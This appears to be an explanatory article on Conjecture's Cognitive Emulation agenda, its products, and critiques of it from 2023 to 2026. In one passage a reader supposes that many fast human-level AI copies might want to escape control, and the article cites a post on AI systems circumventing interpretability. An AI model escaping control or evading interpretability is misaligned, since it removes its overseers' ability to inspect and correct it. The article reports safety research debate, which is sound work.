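
In April 2025, the newest article on Conjecture's website was still Edwards's tutorial from 13 December. By August, Conjecture was looking for "new partners for Tactics, the foundation of Cognitive Emulation" on its product page, without specifying whether it wanted customers, investors or other developers. It advertised Tactics as a revolutionary advance over conventional LLMs and agents but gave no comparison to support this. Since Tactics relied on conventional LLMs, any advantage had to come from the code around them.

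Conjecture also offered to automate business workflows "using Cognitive Emulation". It probably meant its current software by this, as Leahy had in early 2024, and not the last phase of the roadmap.

The company was still building custom software for what it called select enterprise partners. It named none of them on the product page and gave no figures for users or revenue. There is good evidence that people could build and play simple games on Tactics, but none that it had many users or earned much money.

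In March 2026, Leahy announced in a retrospective on his personal website that the Conjecture project was ending. He was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence, as its US Director. He had previously advised the organisation, and in 2023 he had worked with it to press governments to pause AGI development. CoEm had always depended on nobody building superintelligence first, and Leahy's new job dealt directly with that condition.

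Three months later, Conjecture's website still described a team of researchers and engineers building LLMs and CoEm and helping customers benefit from them. The newest article listed there was the December 2024 roadmap, so probably nobody had updated the description.

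## How outside observers judged the agenda and the research

Most of the detailed outside judgments of CoEm date from 2023 and concern the February proposal and Conjecture's earlier research. The company did not present Tactics and CTAC until late 2024, so these judgments do not cover its later products.

### Objections to the February 2023 proposal

Readers on LessWrong, the forum where Conjecture posted the proposal, most often complained that it gave too little detail to evaluate. One reader called the proposal a wish and argued that if developers knew how to build human-like systems without Magic, little of the alignment problem would remain.

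Three readers spent a few hours on the post and published *Questions about Conjecure’s CoEm proposal*. They asked which building blocks Conjecture would use, what would count as a CoEm experiment, and how it planned to minimise Magic. Someone replied on Conjecture's behalf and promised a follow-up post within a couple of weeks, but when somebody later asked whether it was still coming, they got no answer. The closest thing to a follow-up was the December 2024 roadmap, which described building blocks but left how to reproduce human cognition for later.

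One of their questions concerned the agenda's core hope of predicting what a system will be able to do. If neuroscientists fully understood a two-year-old's brain, they could say what the child can do today, but not what that person will be able to do at thirty. Understanding a CoEm might likewise reveal only its present abilities. The roadmap partly answers this. If a system learns only by adding programs to a library, as Voyager did in Minecraft, developers can inspect each addition, but they would still have to predict what the programs can do together.

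The three readers also doubted that people are as easy to redirect as Conjecture had suggested. You can often change what an equally powerful neighbour does by changing the incentives, but it is very hard to change what the neighbour wants. Conjecture's example of paid workers is about incentives, since a worker who takes a new job for the money still wants the money. A CoEm was supposed to have no desires, so Conjecture would have needed another way to redirect it, which the post did not name.

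Other readers thought the project would take too long. One expected mainstream AI to become catastrophically dangerous within about five years and guessed that CoEm would need 10 to 15. That guess rested partly on a misunderstanding, because the reader had in mind an AI modelled on the brain's circuits, which Conjecture had ruled out. Another reader raised the same worry without relying on that misunderstanding, arguing that there is probably only a small gap between an AI that can help a great deal with alignment and one that is very dangerous. If someone else's black-box AI became that helpful with alignment before CoEm did, CoEm would have little time to catch up.

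A more hopeful reader pointed to the race to sequence the human genome, in which a rival started nearly seven years after the original project, used a different technology, and finished at about the same time. The comparison doesn't help Conjecture much, because the rival had a faster method and Conjecture had conceded that its own was slower.

A former intern wrote an account of Conjecture's strategy in mid-2023 and published it about six months later. According to this account, Conjecture assumed in its CoEm agenda that governments would stop anyone from building a competitive but unsafe AI. The company therefore did not have to keep the "alignment tax" low, meaning the money, time and performance a developer gives up to make a system safe.

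CoEm also reminded some readers of the hand-designed AI that preceded deep learning. One said that this approach had not worked at all until the field switched to Magic. The best reply is that the older systems had nothing like an LLM to supply intuition. Leahy added in December 2024 that computer science has no theory for predicting which problems need a neural network. For example, a network recognises dogs easily, but doing so in ordinary code is "hell". Until someone finds such a theory, he proposed using as much code as possible and putting limits on the neural parts.

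An amateur chess player saw a problem with Conjecture's chess example. The player looks only a few moves ahead and relies mostly on a feeling for good moves, which comes from puzzles and practice and can't be taught by explanation. AlphaZero seemed to work the same way. If so, a program that is good at chess for the same reasons as humans will contain a lot of Magic, and Conjecture could not both copy human thought faithfully and minimize Magic.

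Even if every part of a system is readable, the whole may not be. One reader argued that developers have to demonstrate that the whole is readable for each design, rather than assume it of any system with separate components. Another replied that people could read and edit all of a CoEm's connections, restore it to an earlier state and rerun it thousands of times. That would make a CoEm easier to study than a human, but developers can do the same with an LLM, and LLMs are still black boxes. The causal trace that Leahy described in mid-2023 is a better answer, though he was describing a hypothetical system.

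Several readers doubted that limiting a system to human-level ability would keep it safe. A single human-level AI working at human speed offers a firm little that it could not get by hiring someone. A thousand of them running a thousand times faster would be a completely different system, and Conjecture would have to make all of it safe. One reader thought that such copies might want to escape but, if they had roughly human values, would probably not want to kill everyone. Conjecture could not rely on this because it planned to leave out most human values. It relied instead on the system having no goals of its own and on users being careful.

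*A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, an essay apparently from spring 2023, shows that much would depend on those users. It quotes Leahy as saying he expected that making a CoEm superhuman would be a straightforward matter of "changing variables", and that people would then die. He expected Conjecture to work with one or more governments to keep the system secure. The essayist replied that outsiders would have to take a secured CoEm's safety on trust, as they do with a black box, and that others might copy the design with less care.

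The essayist still thought CoEm was worth exploring and suggested a possible design, more specific than anything in Conjecture's post. An LLM with no training in code would do the planning and ask in plain English for any software it needed. A person could read the request before a programmer or a specialised model wrote the code.

Conjecture had also claimed that people have a lot of experience in building safe and beneficial systems out of humans. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to AI safety debates, objected that the world was in danger largely because people do not know how to do this. He cited, among other evidence, the race between AI companies, which Conjecture itself had given as its reason for secrecy. Another reader replied that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. That is true, but people learned many of those safety rules from accidents, and Conjecture's plan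 was meant for a technology whose first serious accident might leave no chance to learn from it.

One reader said the announcement "massively" lowered the expected value of Conjecture's future work. This reader argued that a small organisation is useful when others can adopt its results, as they could with Conjecture's interpretability research, but that CoEm was unconnected to anyone else's work and would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. A supporter accepted that risk because people mostly don't know how to do alignment, and welcomed a proposal that was really different and not obviously bad. The supporter also thought that researchers usually neglect projects with a small chance of a very large success.

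Others were glad that Conjecture had a plan at all. One reader could not be optimistic without more details, but preferred the agenda to what they took to be OpenAI's plan of learning by trial and error how to make Magic safe. Another thought lawmakers could turn the idea into a simple rule that an AI may do nothing you couldn't pay an employee to do. A sceptic who considered CoEm harder to build than any AGI still said it might be the best idea left if all the others were worse.

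### The anonymous critique of June 2023

The longest outside assessment is *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published on 12 June 2023. One of its two authors was a technical researcher with more than four years' experience, and the other was a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, a movement that funds much of the work on AI safety. They stayed anonymous for professional reasons and warned readers not to assume they were completely unbiased.

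They considered most of Conjecture's published research low-quality. They first wrote that all of it together would at best meet the standard of a workshop paper, which is lower than that of a conference paper, but later revised this to say that it would not meet even the workshop standard. They complained that Conjecture did not make its assumptions or its degree of confidence clear, chose its evidence selectively, and often failed to follow up isolated observations.

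Their main examples came from before CoEm and included a post that described LLMs as simulators of many different characters, and the "polytope lens", a way of studying a neural network through the regions of its internal activity in which it behaves like a simple linear function. They had less to say about CoEm itself. They thought it was extremely challenging, and hard to evaluate while Conjecture withheld the details. They suggested that Conjecture show the details to a small group of trusted researchers.

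The critics also worried about the business model. By their account, venture capitalists owned about a third of Conjecture and the founders controlled most of the votes, with no special safeguards. If the company found a good product, a competitor could copy it and run it on a stronger model. Conjecture would then have to train state-of-the-art models itself, which would add to the AI race, or buy them from the companies it criticised. The critics thought it would probably get stuck on product development and turn to scaling LLMs.

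Outside observers seem to have been half right. Conjecture never showed evidence of a successful product, but there is no public sign that it joined the race to train larger models. Its 2024 tutorials used a model that Meta had built.

The critics also questioned Leahy's trustworthiness. Citing confidential sources, they said that Conjecture presented itself as much more focused on products to investors than to funders from the effective altruism community. A commenter who had spoken to current and former staff had heard that Leahy was very direct with investors about reducing existential risk, and public evidence doesn't settle the matter.

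Conjecture's executives called the critique "a hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that the company's research output had been weak and said they had already written about this publicly. But they objected that the critics had attacked outdated strategies, ignored the company's current direction and drawn on confidential August 2022 discussions with funders. They also thought the critics were blaming the wrong company for the race, since OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they wanted to.

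The critics replied that more than 90% of their critique rested on public information and their own impressions. They also said Conjecture had published too little about CoEm for them to discuss it in depth, which is fair, since outsiders can judge a company only by what it has published.

Readers were divided over the critique, which by one commenter's count had a net score of 154 from 136 votes on the Effective Altruism Forum but 24 from 105 votes on LessWrong. One defender argued that it made little sense to grade Conjecture's results as conference papers, because the company had been looking for a rare big success through research sprints of about two weeks and had labelled most of the results preliminary. The critics asked how else anyone could evaluate an organisation with $10 million and a staff of about twenty. However, they stopped advising people not to work at Conjecture and said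 instead that they would generally recommend most other AI safety organisations first.

A commenter who knew some of the founders from EleutherAI and considered Leahy a friend was not convinced by the attack on his character, but shared some of the frustration with Conjecture's research. The commenter thought only a few posts had been as good and original as expected, including one on the polytope lens and one on how AI systems might circumvent interpretability. The commenter suggested that outside experts review CoEm, since Conjecture seemed to be trying to do cognitive science entirely in-house.

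Leahy may have been too harsh on one line of work when he wrote of "many months of dead ends" before CoEm. Conjecture's researchers had published early results on sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into more readable components. The method later became very popular in interpretability, which supports the reader who had valued research that others could adopt. But many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, lead author on the sparse autoencoder work, left after the company turned to CoEm.

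### Responses to the December 2024 roadmap

The roadmap gave readers more to discuss, and Leahy answered several of them on LessWrong. One reader gave what Leahy considered a good summary of the five phases, then asked where alignment came in. Most alignment researchers start with the hard problems, such as whether a system will keep its goals when it changes itself, but Conjecture seemed to be leaving these until last.

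Leahy replied that he hoped to make such problems irrelevant. He said that if developers can't ensure a system will behave properly, they can instead build one they can control and learn from that. He thought people talk about an AI's goals only because they don't understand its mechanisms, much as they use psychology to predict a person when they don't understand cell biology.

The reader was not persuaded, and thought it would be easy to make progress on simple, readable systems without getting closer to the ones that matter. Developers also often give up readability for capability. Leahy answered that this choice was ultimately a problem for governance. That is a large concession, because the roadmap had promised that the same solutions would make AI both beneficial and safe.

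They also disagreed about the Empty Language Model. Leahy said that he could not afford the computing power or the staff, while the reader thought a PhD student with two graphics processors might make some progress. Another reader had almost managed to remove information about who the basketball player Michael Jordan was from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using only his name. This suggests that researchers could study part of the problem cheaply, although removing information about one person is very different from removing every fact.

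One reader supported the proposal to build on Voyager, thinking that agents that reason in readable code offered one of the best chances of survival, partly because the industry was already moving in a similar direction. But the same reader thought the later phases would probably take too long, and wanted Conjecture to work on making ordinary LLM agents follow instructions. Leahy described CoEm as a "grubby engineering compromise" that met the minimum requirements for doing science. He thought any more optimistic plan depended on luck.

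The head of LessWrong was much harsher and wrote that Conjecture had lost the plot. He had valued its focus on the danger that AI could kill or permanently disempower everyone, and he read the roadmap as a rant against AI-generated art and useful coding tools. Leahy replied that he and his co-authors had published more than 100 pages on extinction risk only a month before. He said the roadmap was a technical agenda about complexity, which he considered the core of the problem. The complaint is understandable, because although the roadmap opens with extinction, it also spends a good deal of space on social media and fake pictures of baby peacocks.

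Nobody in this discussion reported having tried Tactics or CTAC.

### Later assessments

Later assessments are scarce. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, a yearly survey of the field, came out less than four weeks after the roadmap. Its compilers were not specialists in most of the work they covered, spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. Both this survey and the previous year's link to the anonymous critique from June 2023, so a reader looking for an outside opinion at the end of 2024 could easily have found that older one.

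The former intern's account is the most informative one from inside the company, and members of Conjecture commented on a draft. The intern had expected the company to be pursuing CoEm but found that this did not match what people were doing. Conjecture was also trying to persuade people to stop seeing ever larger black boxes as the natural path to AGI, and it could offer CoEm as an alternative.

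In the short term, CoEm only had to show that using smaller LLMs and moving more of the reasoning into steps people could check could make a system more bounded. The intern noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring similar ideas. The intern thought the greatest risk was that Conjecture would become isolated and leave its beliefs unchecked.

A former senior researcher wrote in early 2026 that he had formed most of his core ideas in 2022 and 2023, especially at Conjecture. He listed his part in starting the boom in sparse autoencoders among his achievements but did not mention CoEm. His view of LLMs was also far less pessimistic than the one CoEm started from. He thought current LLMs posed little threat and were relatively easy to align, although he expected agents that keep learning after release to be much harder to align.

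Events have supported the sceptics of 2023 on capability. As of December 2026, general-purpose agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Conjecture never demonstrated anything comparable. But the problem CoEm was meant to address remains, because these agents still run on large neural networks whose inner workings nobody understands well.
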